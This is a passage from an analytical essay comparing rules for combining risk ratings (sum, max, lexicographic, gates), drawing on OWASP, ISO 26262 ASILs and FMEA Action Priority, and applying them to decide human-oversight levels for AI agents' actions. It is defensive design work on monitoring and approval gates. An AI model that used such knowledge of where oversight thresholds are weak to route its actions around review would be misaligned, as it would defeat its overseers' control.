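The factors include the agent's autonomy, access to tools, memory and ability to modify itself, and each is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.5 if an attack is only theoretical, and 0.97 by default. The uplift is never negative, so a harmless agent cannot offset a severe flaw.

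The ten factors can still offset one another. With a flaw rated 4.0 and the default multiplier, an agent that can freely alter its own tools and code but has 0 on every other factor scores 4.6. An agent with 0.5 on every factor scores 6.9, though it is far from obvious that this agent is more dangerous. The last step accounts for existing safeguards by multiplying the result by a number from 0.67 to 1. Strong safeguards can therefore reduce the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, which OWASP classes as medium.

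### Arithmetic on grades

All five formulas do arithmetic on grades that mostly form ordinal scales. Relabelling the grades can therefore reverse a ranking, as it did for cases B and F. Suppose a bank adopts the finance score but considers the top grade much worse than the middle one, so it numbers the grades 1, 2 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 3. The hedge fund's grades of 1, 3, 3 and 1 become 1, 5, 5 and 1, which average 3.0. The news strategy's grades of 2, 2, 3 and 2 become 2, 2, 5 and 2, which average 2.75. The fund looked safer before the change, at 2.0 against 2.25, but now it looks riskier.

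The relabelling does not fix the masking. The old threshold of 2.5 was halfway between the top two grades. That midpoint is now 3.5, and the fund still falls below it, as it would no matter how large the bank made the top number.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with risk matrices, which are tables that turn two or more ratings into a risk class. The basic problem is that adding and multiplying have no defined meaning on an ordinal scale. People readily multiply 3 by 1 even when the numbers stand for "high risk" and "low severity", which nobody would try to multiply as words.

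Krisper also objects that the choice between adding and multiplying is arbitrary, and the choice affects the order. Case E, the deletion with the profile (4,4,1), ranks above an action with the profile (3,3,2) when the grades are added (9 against 8), but below it when they are multiplied (16 against 18). A form's designer has to pick one operation, and nothing in the grades justifies preferring either.

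The most serious problem on the list is probably risk inversion, where the smaller risk gets the higher score. In Krisper's example, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every half year. The car scores 6 (impact 2 × frequency 3) and the plane scores 4 (impact 4 × frequency 1), even though the plane loses more oil, at 200 litres a year. Krisper puts the car's annual loss at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the inversion is worse than Krisper's figures suggest.

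Krisper cites work by Anthony Cox, a long-standing critic of risk matrices, showing that rankings can be worse than random when the ratings are negatively correlated. Novelty and consequence could well be negatively correlated for agents, because a careful company tries new tools where little can go wrong and gives an agent high-stakes jobs only after long practice. Many different actions would then have similar middling totals, and the sum would do little to distinguish them.

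OWASP acknowledges part of the problem. It tells users not to average its scores across findings, and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent because both are in the critical band. It still considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because a band boundary lies between them. This advice is sensible, but it applies only to reading the final score. Calculating that score already involves adding ten factors, each rated on a three-step scale with the same weakness.

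### When adding is sound

Adding grades is reasonable if they are logarithmic, meaning that each step up multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. Suppose each consequence grade is ten times as costly as the one below, starting at $100, and each novelty grade makes an error ten times as likely as the one below, starting at 1 in 10,000. An action with consequence 3 and novelty 1 has an expected loss of $10,000 × 1/10,000, which is $1. An action with consequence 1 and novelty 3 also has an expected loss of $1, from $100 × 1/100. Both pairs of grades add up to 4, and one more point on either scale raises the expected loss to $10.

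If each step up in grade represents a tenfold increase in the underlying quantity, adding the grades is the same as multiplying the quantities, and the grades are no longer merely ordinal. Relabeling grades 1, 2, 3 as 1, 2, 5 would be a mistake, because it would turn a tenfold step into a thousandfold one. The factor can be a number other than ten, and it can differ between dimensions. If each consequence grade multiplied the harm by 100 while each novelty grade multiplied the chance of error by ten, consequence would need twice the weight.

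Krisper's oil-leak example supports this defence better than it supports the critique. Each grade on its impact scale is ten times the one below, and each grade on its frequency scale, which runs from yearly to daily, is between four and twelve times the one below. Adding the grades gives the car and the plane 5 each. Their risks differ by less than a factor of ten, so a tie is about right, and the inversion came from multiplying the grades. Krisper also says that the hazard ratings car makers add together under the ISO 26262 standard are logarithmic.

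Multiplying grades instead requires assuming that a 3 stands for three times as much as a 1. On the Cloud Security Alliance's scale of 1 to 3, the agent that changes live access policies would then be 54 times as risky as the marketing tool, and no system could be more than 81 times as risky as another. These ratios seem too small, since a failure by the marketing tool means a poor paragraph, while a failure by the agent could open a company's systems to intruders.

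The definitions of the three agent ratings do not guarantee logarithmic steps. "Trivial", "limited", "serious" and "severe" could be any distance apart. Novelty has a further problem at the top of its scale, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If an agent gets even routine actions wrong once in 50 tries, its error rate cannot rise by three more tenfold steps.

An organisation can get closer by putting numbers in its definitions, for example by setting consequence 2 at losses of about $1,000 and consequence 3 at about $10,000. Krisper would go further and replace the grades with estimated ranges and a simulation. A wide range can show how little anyone knows about an action's error rate, which a single novelty grade cannot. This method is better where someone has the data and the time, but it is a lot of work for an action as small as a $20 refund.

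## How does the car industry turn three hazard ratings into one safety level?

Car makers have been adding up hazard grades since 2011, when the first edition of ISO 26262 came out. This international standard covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, including their software. ISO has marked the current edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), for revision. The standard deals with malfunctions that could injure people, such as an airbag that inflates for no reason. Schildbach (2018) points out in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that damage to property does not count.

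Early in a project, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list the ways a system could malfunction and pair each malfunction with the driving situations where it might happen. ISO calls each pair a hazardous event; one example is steering that turns by itself on a motorway. The engineers then grade every event on three scales.

| Grade | Severity (S): how bad are the injuries? | Exposure (E): how often is a vehicle in this situation? | Controllability (C): can the driver or others avoid the harm? |
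|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost never | Yes, in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate | Less than once a year for most drivers | Yes, easily |
| 2 | Severe, but survival is probable | A few times a year for most drivers | Usually, for at least 90% of people |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Once a month or more for an average driver | With difficulty or not at all |
| 4 | (no such grade) | On almost every drive | (no such grade) |

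The three grades determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. The following table is from Mohan's *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2018). A dash means the event gets no ASIL, so the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | – | – | – |
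| S1 | E2 | – | – | – |
| S1 | E3 | – | – | A |
| S1 | E4 | – | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | – | – | – |
| S2 | E2 | – | – | A |
| S2 | E3 | – | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | – | – | A |
| S3 | E2 | – | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Engineers can look up the ASIL in a table, and Schildbach explains that every cell follows from the sum S + E + C. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Events that total 6 or less, or that have a zero on any scale, get no ASIL. Multiplying the grades, as engineers do in the older failure mode and effects analysis, could not produce this table with any set of cut-offs, because (S3, E4, C1) and (S3, E2, C2) both multiply to 12 but get B and A respectively.

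Of the 36 combinations without a zero, one gets ASIL D, three get C, six get B, eight get A and eighteen get no ASIL. A max rule would put 24 of the 36 at the top level, because that many contain an S3, an E4 or a C3. When the ratings are added instead, low ratings can mask a high one. Three of the twelve combinations with a possibly fatal outcome get no ASIL, because the situation is rare and people can usually avoid the harm.

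### What an ASIL requires

An ASIL determines how rigorously a manufacturer has to develop the parts involved. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists unwanted airbag deployment as ASIL D, failed brake lights as B, and failed rear lights on both sides as A. For every event with an ASIL, engineers write a safety goal, such as preventing unintended steering. The technical requirements they derive from the goal inherit its ASIL.

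ISO 26262 recommends methods more strongly at higher levels. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) uses software error handling as an example. At C, the only mechanism that ISO highly recommends is graceful degradation, which keeps a reduced service running after a fault. At D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy. For random hardware failures, Schildbach gives targets of 10 per billion hours at D and 100 per billion hours at both B and C.

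All of this happens before the vehicle is on sale. Even ASIL D does not require anyone to watch the vehicle or approve what it does. An ASIL is therefore closer to a decision about how thoroughly to test an agent before deploying it than to an oversight level.

ISO also uses a max rule, at a later step. A requirement that serves several safety goals inherits the highest ASIL among them, since a brake controller that serves a D goal and an A goal has to be good enough for the D goal. If several pieces of software share a computer, the manufacturer likewise has to develop all of them to the highest ASIL present, unless engineers can show that they cannot interfere with one another. Exposure and controllability, by contrast, are factors in a single risk, so a low grade on either one reduces that risk.

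### One hazard worked through

Manufacturers rarely publish their hazard analyses, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) contains a complete one. The unmanned vehicle follows a roadworks vehicle along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 km/h.

In one event that Stolte and colleagues rate, a steering command exceeds the vehicle's specified limits and the vehicle swings quickly into much faster traffic. They grade severity S3 because of the difference in speed, exposure E4 because the vehicle drives on the hard shoulder in every deployment, and controllability C3 because other drivers would have great difficulty avoiding the vehicle. The total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D.

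In an early version of the analysis, the general goal of staying on the hard shoulder had a high ASIL, which the sensors, control software and steering all inherited. The team then added a separate goal of limiting the steering angle. When the limit works, a steering fault can only make the vehicle drift sideways at about 0.4 metres per second. Car drivers behind it can brake or move over, so controllability improves to C1 and the total falls to 8, which is ASIL B. If trucks hide the vehicle from the traffic behind, the grades are S2, E4 and C2, which also total 8.

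The steering limit is still rated D, so the team had to meet the strictest requirements only for this narrow function, not for everything that keeps the vehicle on course. A payment ceiling can do the same for an agent. If the agent cannot exceed or change the ceiling, its owner can be less strict about the agent's judgement but needs to test the ceiling very carefully.

The low speed also helps explain why obstacle detection gets no ASIL here, even though it sounds like the most safety-critical part of an unmanned vehicle. If the vehicle fails to react to a person standing in front of it, the event is rated S2, E2 and C1. These ratings total only 5, because such situations are uncommon and people can step aside.

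### Why adding is defensible here

Adding the ratings works if their scales are logarithmic, and ISO's wording suggests that at least two of the three are. Chris Hobbs and Patrick Lee report in *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* (Electronic Design, 2013) that ISO describes neighbouring classes of exposure, and of controllability, as an order of magnitude apart. ISO does not specify whether that means a factor of two or ten, but Hobbs and Lee infer ten from its examples. For instance, controllability class C2 means that at least 90% of people can usually avoid the harm, so up to 10% cannot. A tenfold step down to C1 would reduce that to at most 1%.

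Suppose that a malfunction occurs. The harm to expect from it is roughly

P(vehicle is in the situation) × P(nobody averts the harm) × size of the injury.

If each additional grade multiplies its factor by ten, this product is proportional to 10^(S + E + C), and the sum of the grades is the logarithm of the expected harm plus a constant. Each letter then covers a tenfold range of expected harm, so a malfunction at D is on average about a thousand times as harmful as one at A.

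This argument also needs severity to have tenfold steps, but Hobbs and Lee report no statement that it does. Engineers usually grade severity with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical ranking of injuries, although ISO allows other scales. In the ASIL table, however, the grades (S2, E4, C3) and (S3, E3, C3) both give a C, which implies that one grade of severity offsets a tenfold difference in exposure. On that reading, an S3 injury counts as much as ten S2 injuries or a hundred S1 injuries. Treating severity as logarithmic, as Krisper does, therefore seems to be a value judgement, since plenty of people would consider a death more than a hundred times as bad as a moderate injury.

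Engineers can grade exposure by how often a situation arises or by how much of the driving time it takes up, and Krisper warns that switching between the two could change the grade entirely. For example, a driver might reverse out of a parking space at the start of almost every trip, which is E4 by frequency. But if reversing takes 20 seconds of a 40-minute trip, it fills less than 1% of the driving time. Hobbs and Lee give 1% to 10% as the range for E3, so by duration the grade is E2 at most. For an event with S3 and C3, switching from frequency to duration lowers the ASIL from D to B or lower.

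The boundaries between the frequency grades are also vague. E2 covers situations that occur a few times a year for the great majority of drivers, while E3 covers those that an average driver meets at least once a month. Krisper asks where a situation that arises six times a year belongs, and how large a "great majority" is. Frequency also depends on geography. Hobbs and Lee give the example of black ice on a bridge, which is more common in Manitoba than in Florida.

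Lowering a rating by one grade, from D to C, halves the development effort, according to Krisper. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives engineers a method and example results for systems that control a vehicle's motion. Still, *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that manufacturers have a financial reason to prefer lower ratings. Language models are weak at assigning ASILs on the benchmark *SAFARI* (2026).

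### A zero works as an exemption

A zero in ISO 26262 has the opposite effect to a floor. A floor guarantees a minimum level whatever the other grades are, while a zero guarantees that the event gets no ASIL. This fits the logarithmic reading, because an event that injures nobody has zero expected harm however often it happens, rather than one-tenth the harm of a light injury.

The exemption rarely changes the result, because with a zero on one scale the total can reach 7 in only two cases, (S3, E4, C0) and (S0, E4, C3). Stolte and colleagues give an example of the first, in which the protective vehicle accelerates by itself while a person is driving it in a convoy. The crash could kill someone and the situation arises on every trip to the roadworks, but the heavy vehicle picks up speed so slowly that the driver has time to brake. They therefore grade controllability C0, and the event gets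 no ASIL, although its total of 7 would otherwise give it an A.

Exposure ratings of zero need more care. In another event in the analysis, the vehicle follows the hard shoulder without a leading vehicle and drifts into traffic. Stolte and colleagues rate its exposure E0 because the operating instructions forbid starting the automated mode without a leading vehicle. If crews ignored the instructions on every deployment, exposure would be E4, the total would be 8 and the safety level would be B.

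An organisation could exempt some agent actions in a similar way, such as those that only read public documents. But a system prompt telling an agent never to touch the production database is no better a reason for a zero than those operating instructions. Removing the agent's access to the database is a much better reason.

### How far the ratings match those for agents

Severity corresponds to consequence, although ISO's version is much narrower. None of the seven example actions would normally injure anyone, so all of them would be S0 and exempt.

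Controllability corresponds only partly to reversibility. Both reduce the harm an error causes, but controllability is about preventing harm before it happens, while reversibility is about repairing it afterwards. A driver may avoid a fatal crash by braking in time, but nobody can undo one. Similarly, if a payment system holds each of an agent's $20 refunds for a day before paying it, someone can cancel a mistaken refund during that time. This would improve a controllability grade, but the reversibility grade may stay at 4 because the payment is no easier to undo once it has been made.

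Exposure differs from novelty, and the two can even move in opposite directions. A situation that arises on every drive gets the highest exposure grade, while an action that an agent performs every day gets the lowest novelty grade. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes ISO's definition of exposure as being in a situation that can be hazardous "if coincident with the failure mode under analysis". Exposure therefore measures how often a malfunction would matter, regardless of how likely the malfunction is.

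The difference goes deeper than the choice of scales. The full expected loss from a hazard is

P(malfunction) × P(situation) × P(nobody averts the harm) × harm.

Engineers following the ISO standard assume that the malfunction happens when they rate severity, exposure and controllability. The resulting safety level, or ASIL, determines how hard they have to work to make the malfunction unlikely. An oversight rule that adds novelty to the other ratings uses it as a stand-in for the probability of error, and so treats that probability as an input. Under ISO's approach, a low probability of error is a requirement that the manufacturer has to meet.

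A rule for agents that was closer to ISO's would leave novelty out of the total. The strength of the evidence of reliability required would depend on how serious an action's consequence is and how likely it is that the consequence could be averted or undone. The novelty rating would help in judging whether that evidence exists. For the routine deletion of old customer records, a low novelty rating could no longer offset the two 4s. The agent's owner would need a track record for the agent that is strong enough to justify risking a severe and permanent loss, and having done the job often is only part of that.

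*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the definition of a malfunction, which covers failures and unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". An agent that misreads an ambiguous request may not have malfunctioned in this sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, is a closer match for many agent errors because it covers hazards from vehicle systems that work as designed but not well enough. Its diagrams add a fourth factor, "occurrence", but neither standard defines the term, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* points out.

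### What changes when nobody is watching

Hobbs and Lee argue that without a human driver, the controllability rating will always be close to its worst. They conclude that manufacturers of driverless cars would have to classify every safety-related component as ASIL D, unless ISO changes the standard to recognise control by something other than a person.

Their premise is reasonable for a car with passengers and no driver, and Schildbach also expects C3 in general. But the conclusion does not follow from the table, because severity and exposure still affect the level when nobody can intervene. Of the twelve combinations with C3, one is rated D, two C, three B and three A, and three get no ASIL. Hobbs and Lee also concede in an endnote that passengers and people outside the vehicle count towards controllability, which is why Stolte and colleagues could give their unmanned vehicle a C1 for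 slow drifting.

Later work on driverless vehicles supports this. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) rates six safety goals, each in three settings, for delivery vans that drive themselves around a depot. Eight of the 18 ratings are below ASIL A, and none is a D. When speeds are under 10 miles per hour and people's access is restricted, only the goal of limiting speed and acceleration gets an ASIL, which is an A. When speeds reach up to 25 miles per hour and people can walk anywhere, three of the six goals get a C. Pandey and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the slow, restricted setting.

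For agents, this suggests that removing the human monitor should worsen one rating without automatically moving every action to the top level. A sandbox trial is still harmless if nobody is watching, but the production traffic change has a reversibility grade of 1 only if someone will notice a fault. If the agent makes that change at night with nobody on call, a 3 is probably more accurate. Under the sum rule, the total then rises from 6 to 8, and the action needs an automated check instead of sampled review.

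In a driverless vehicle, an automatic fallback can do some of the absent driver's job. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose two grades for the controllability of such vehicles, each from 0 (best) to 3 (worst). "Transferability" (T) measures how reliably the vehicle can hand control to a backup system that brings it to a safe state in time. "Predictability" (P) measures how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's movements. The combined grade is T plus a penalty based on P, with the total capped at 3. The penalty is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3.

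Shinde and colleagues compare the penalty rule with a max rule, which takes the higher of the two grades and which they call conservative. But the max rule is not always stricter. A vehicle with T2 and P2 gets a 3 under the penalty rule but only a 2 under the max rule, which does not add the two moderate weaknesses together. A vehicle with T0 and P3 gets a 2 under the penalty rule and a 3 under the max rule. They present the penalty rule as an illustration and leave the choice of rule to standards bodies.

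Two of their precautions are useful for agents whichever rule an organisation picks. The first is to compare the designed fallback with the one available in the actual situation. A vehicle designed to pull over cannot do so if the shoulder is blocked, and a rollback that works in testing may fail after other systems have started using the new data.

The second is a ban on double counting. Engineers following the ISO standard normally rate a system as if it had no internal safety mechanisms, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* explains. Shinde and colleagues say that if a fallback has already improved the controllability grade, it generally cannot also count as a safety measure for meeting the resulting ASIL. Likewise, if a tested rollback is the reason the traffic change has a reversibility grade of 1, the organisation should not also list that rollback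 as the check required by the change's oversight level.

### Splitting a level between two parts

High ASILs are expensive, and some complex components cannot meet them at all. ISO therefore allows "ASIL decomposition", in which two redundant parts share a requirement and each meets a lower level. Mohan lists the permitted splits:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, or B + B |
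| C | B + A |
| B | A + A |
| Any level | The same level + no ASIL |

The levels in these splits also add up to the original level, if A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3, D as 4 and no ASIL as 0. On the logarithmic reading, this could work because the probability that two parts both fail, if they fail independently, is the product of their separate probabilities, and multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding levels.

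The parts have to be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to meet the requirement alone. Mohan considers decomposition an indispensable tool that can save money, but Krisper says it increases costs tremendously because the parts have to be independent, redundant and diverse.

Independence is especially hard to achieve in software. Schildbach cites research showing that separate teams writing the same program are likely to make the same mistakes. A company that has one language model check another's actions faces a similar problem, particularly if the two models share training data or come from the same developer. The company would need to measure how often both models miss the same error before treating them as independent checks.

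Oversight levels also do not add up as ASILs do. Two rounds of sampled review at level 2 cannot replace human approval at level 4, because both reviews happen after the action. Decomposition might work better with two checks that can each block an action. For a bank transfer, these could be a fixed limit on the amount and a separate test that the recipient is on an approved list, though each catches only some errors.

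## What happens when one dimension is ranked above the others?

In the car industry's table, a low exposure grade can offset a high severity grade. A lexicographic rule never allows this, because it uses lower-ranked dimensions only to break ties. People often make everyday choices this way. *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* (Shi, Wang and Zhang, 2020) cites an experiment in which about two-thirds of the participants used such rules to evaluate smartphones.

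If consequence is ranked first, then reversibility, then novelty, an action with a consequence rating of 3 ranks above every action with a consequence rating of 2, even if the first is routine and easy to undo and the second is new and permanent. Peter Fishburn surveyed such lexicographic rules in *Lexicographic Orders, Utilities and Decision Rules* (1974) and later classed them as "strongly noncompensatory". In *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories*, Fishburn (1977) writes that the question "How much better?" is irrelevant for such preferences. The order depends only on which of two options is higher on each dimension, so relabelling the top grade cannot reverse it, although it could if the ratings were added.

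### From a ranking to a level

The rule puts the 64 profiles in order, from (1,1,1) in place 1 to (4,4,4) in place 64. The organisation still has to decide where to divide that order into oversight levels. Four groups of 16, the obvious choice, would each contain a single consequence grade, because each grade covers exactly 16 profiles. The oversight level would then equal the consequence rating, and the other two ratings would have no effect on it.

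| Case | Action | Profile | Place out of 64 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Edit a version-controlled file | (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | Send a $20 refund | (4,1,1) | 13 | 1 |
| C | Change a production traffic setting | (1,4,1) | 49 | 4 |
| D | Try a new tool in a sandbox | (1,1,4) | 4 | 1 |
| E | Delete the only copy of old records | (4,4,1) | 61 | 4 |
| F | Move customer accounts to a new system | (3,3,3) | 43 | 3 |
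| G | Message a customer list with an unfamiliar tool | (4,2,4) | 32 | 2 |

The rule handles E well and no longer wastes a reviewer's time on B or D. It handles G, the message to customers, poorly. G has the highest place in level 2, so it gets only a sampled review, after nobody can unsend the message. The profile directly above it, (1,3,1) in place 33, gets an automated check that can block the action, even though this is a routine action that the operator can easily reverse, albeit one with serious consequences.

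If the groups are uneven, the other ratings can affect the level again. If the organisation keeps the group sizes that the sum rule produced (10, 22, 22 and 10), the refund moves up to level 2 and the traffic setting moves down to level 3. The other five cases stay at the same level. Apart from G's, these levels are arguably better than those from either the max rule or the sum rule.

The order is A, D, B, G, F, C, E however the groups are chosen. So an organisation that wants a person to approve the account migration (F) must also send the traffic setting (C) to a person, even though C has a tested rollback.

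### The weights behind the ranking

On four-grade scales, a weighted sum gives exactly the same order. The score is 16c + 4r + n, where c, r and n are the grades for consequence, reversibility and novelty. Two actions can differ by at most three grades on each dimension, so reversibility and novelty together can shift the score by at most 3 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 15, which is less than the 16 points that one grade of consequence adds. Similarly, novelty can shift the score by at most 3, which is less than the 4 points that one grade of reversibility adds. G scores 52 and the profile (1,3,1) scores 53.

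Jedidi and Kohli (2008), in *Inferring latent class lexicographic rules from choice data*, point out that a linear model with constraints on its weights can represent a lexicographic rule over discrete attributes. No formula that gives each option a single number, linear or not, can represent such a rule over continuous attributes. Shi and colleagues trace this result back at least to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954.

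When one dimension is ranked above the others, it can be impossible to represent the ranking with a single numerical score. Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*. Suppose that consequence is ranked first and is a dollar amount, which can be any real number, and that reversibility has only the grades 1 and 2. For each amount, the score with grade 2 must be higher than the score with grade 1, so the two scores mark the ends of an interval on the number line. These intervals cannot overlap, because a larger amount always outranks a smaller one. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers. There are fewer, so no such score exists.

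Measuring the top-ranked dimension more precisely gives the lower-ranked ones less influence, because they only break ties. If an organisation replaces its four consequence grades with estimates to the nearest dollar, two actions will almost never tie, so reversibility and novelty will almost never affect their order. Shi and colleagues show that a single score can still represent the ranking if only the lowest-ranked attribute is continuous. An organisation could therefore keep grades for consequence and reversibility and replace the novelty rating with a measured error rate.

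Ranking the dimensions this way also makes a strong assumption about their relative importance. Other weights than 16, 4 and 1 can produce the same order, but one grade of consequence must always count for more than 12 grades of novelty. Suppose each novelty grade only doubles the chance of an error. For the ranking to match expected loss, each consequence grade would then have to multiply the harm by more than 2¹², or 4,096, and hardly any organisation defines its grades that way. If "trivial" means $100, "limited" would have to mean over $400,000, "serious" about $1.7 billion and "severe" about $6.9 trillion.

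### Putting reversibility first

An organisation that agrees with *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that reversibility matters most could give it the largest weight in a sum, rank it first, or use it as a gate. A gate is a yes/no test that sets the oversight level if the answer is yes and leaves it to the other ratings if the answer is no. For example, a person must approve any action that nobody can undo, and the consequence rating sets the level for all other actions.

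| Case | Profile | Consequence ranked first | Reversibility ranked first | Gate on irreversibility, then consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (4,1,1) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | (1,4,1) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| D | (1,1,4) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | (4,4,1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| F | (3,3,3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | (4,2,4) | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Both rankings in the table divide the cases into four equal groups. Switching from consequence first to reversibility first moves three cases. The refund goes from a log entry to human approval, and case G rises from level 2 to level 4. The traffic setting drops from human approval to a log entry, which is alarming for a change that could take the service down. Ranking novelty first would be even worse, because the routine deletion of the only copy of old records would get level 1.

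The gate and the ranking treat actions that someone can undo differently. The ranking still assigns different levels to reversibility grades 1, 2 and 3, so C gets the lowest level however severe an outage would be. The gate treats those three grades as the same, and C's consequence rating sends it to a person. An action with the profile (3,1,1), which is laborious to undo but trivial, gets level 3 under the ranking and level 1 under the gate.

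This gate sends 28 of the 64 profiles to a person, compared with 16 under either ranking and 37 under the max rule. It still requires approval for the $20 refund, because irreversibility alone is enough.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an approval gate for actions that are high-risk, irreversible or high-cost. These actions wait until the user approves, rejects or changes them. For medium-risk actions, the user is notified and has a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. Low-risk, reversible, routine actions go ahead and are logged. The rule for this lowest tier is what Fishburn calls a conjunctive model, in which an option is acceptable only if every attribute is acceptable. Fishburn notes that such models seem noncompensatory but do not meet the strict definition, because they depend on whether each attribute passes a threshold as well as on which option is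 better.

Some designers use "gate" for a test that works in the opposite direction. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, score agents' actions so that an insurer can price the losses they cause. Their formula is

score = irreversibility × (weighted sum of blast radius, uncertainty, position in the task and attribution).

Irreversibility is described as a "multiplicative gate" because an action with an irreversibility of zero scores zero whatever its other ratings are. This gate exempts harmless actions, as a zero does in the car industry's table. It does not guarantee a check on irreversible ones, because above zero the formula is compensatory, and a small blast radius can offset high irreversibility.

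When Xu and colleagues removed each dimension in turn, removing irreversibility lowered a rank correlation the most, from 0.948 to 0.751. That is weak evidence for ranking irreversibility first, since their formula multiplies everything else by irreversibility. The formula also suits their read-only example better than it suits C. The traffic change in C can be rolled back, so it gets a low irreversibility value and therefore a low score, even if the outage is costly.

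### Loosening the rule

Strict ranking is often criticized because a tiny difference on the top dimension overrides a large one lower down. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that ranks obeying norms above earning rewards. One action has an expected violation score of 0 and a reward of 10, while another has a violation score of −0.2 and a reward of 15. Under strict ranking, the agent picks the first. The paper proposes letting an expert set a tolerance margin within which the agent treats violation scores as tied. With a margin of 0.5, the agent would pick the second action for its higher reward.

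Margins work for choosing one action from a short list, but they can fail when an organisation has to rank many. Suppose it ranks consequence first, treats a difference of one consequence grade as a tie, and breaks ties by reversibility. An action with the profile (2,2,1) then outranks (1,3,1), and (3,1,1) outranks (2,2,1). But (1,3,1) outranks (3,1,1) because their consequences differ by two grades, so the ranking is circular. Fishburn (1976) mentions judgemental thresholds like this as one possible cause of cyclic preferences.

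Merging grades avoids the circle. If consequence grades 1 and 2 count as low, and 3 and 4 as high, ties are common and every action still has a definite place. With reversibility ranked second and four equal groups, the levels are:

- **Level 4** for high consequence and a reversibility grade of 3 or 4.
- **Level 3** for high consequence and a reversibility grade of 1 or 2.
- **Level 2** for low consequence and a reversibility grade of 3 or 4.
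- **Level 1** for low consequence and a reversibility grade of 1 or 2.

This gives A1, B2, C3, D1, E4, F4 and G2. It is the first ranking here to send both the deletion and the account migration to a person while leaving the traffic setting to an automated check. G is still low and novelty has no influence. The result depends heavily on the boundary between "limited" and "serious" consequences, because crossing it adds two levels.

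### Severity first in the car industry

Car makers have tried to give one rating priority over the others in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways a part or production step could fail and decide which failures to work on. According to Barsalou's *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (2022), the method dates from 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

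The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often its cause arises) and detection (10 means existing checks are least likely to catch it). Teams traditionally multiplied the three ratings into a risk priority number, from 1 to 1,000, and addressed the failures with the highest numbers first.

Very different problems can have the same score. Barsalou compares a failure rated 10, 6 and 2 with one rated 2, 6 and 10. Multiplying the ratings gives 120 in both cases. The first failure threatens someone's life or limbs, although the existing checks are excellent, while customers would barely notice the second.

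Gray (2019), in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, a presentation for the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), objects that the risk priority number weights its three factors equally and cannot distinguish between the combinations of ratings that give 80. Severity ranges from 1 to 10 across the 21 such combinations.

Under the earlier approach, engineers had already added a rule that a severity of 9 or 10 required attention, whatever the product of the ratings (Quality Digest, 2020). The rule did not distinguish a severity of 8 from a severity of 2.

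In June 2019, AIAG and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the ratings with a table called Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). They worked together partly because suppliers to both European and North American manufacturers had needed to use two sets of rating tables, which caused confusion, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). SAE International's *J1739* (2021) also introduced Action Priority, though Barsalou says the standard lets engineers choose between the table and the product.

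The table assigns a high, medium or low priority to each of the 1,000 combinations. Gray says the table weights severity most, then occurrence, then detection. When the priority is high, the team must improve its controls or document why the current ones are enough. When it is medium, the team should do the same, and when it is low, the team may do nothing.

| Severity, occurrence, detection | Product | Action Priority |
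|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 2 | 120 | High |
| 2, 6, 10 | 120 | Low |
| 10, 5, 2 | 100 | High |
| 2, 10, 5 | 100 | Medium |
| 5, 2, 10 | 100 | Low |
| 10, 1, 10 | 100 | Low |

The last three rows show that this is not a lexicographic rule. The failure with a severity of 2 gets a higher priority than those with severities of 5 and 10 because its cause arises so often. In the matrix that Barsalou prints, 76% of the combinations with a severity of 9 or 10 get a high priority, compared with 18% of those with a severity of 4 to 6 and none with a severity of 3 or less. About a third of all combinations get a high priority. A strict severity-first table with the same number of high priorities would give one to every failure with a severity of 8 or more. The handbook's priorities are designed to give severity the most weight while still letting the other ratings overrule it.

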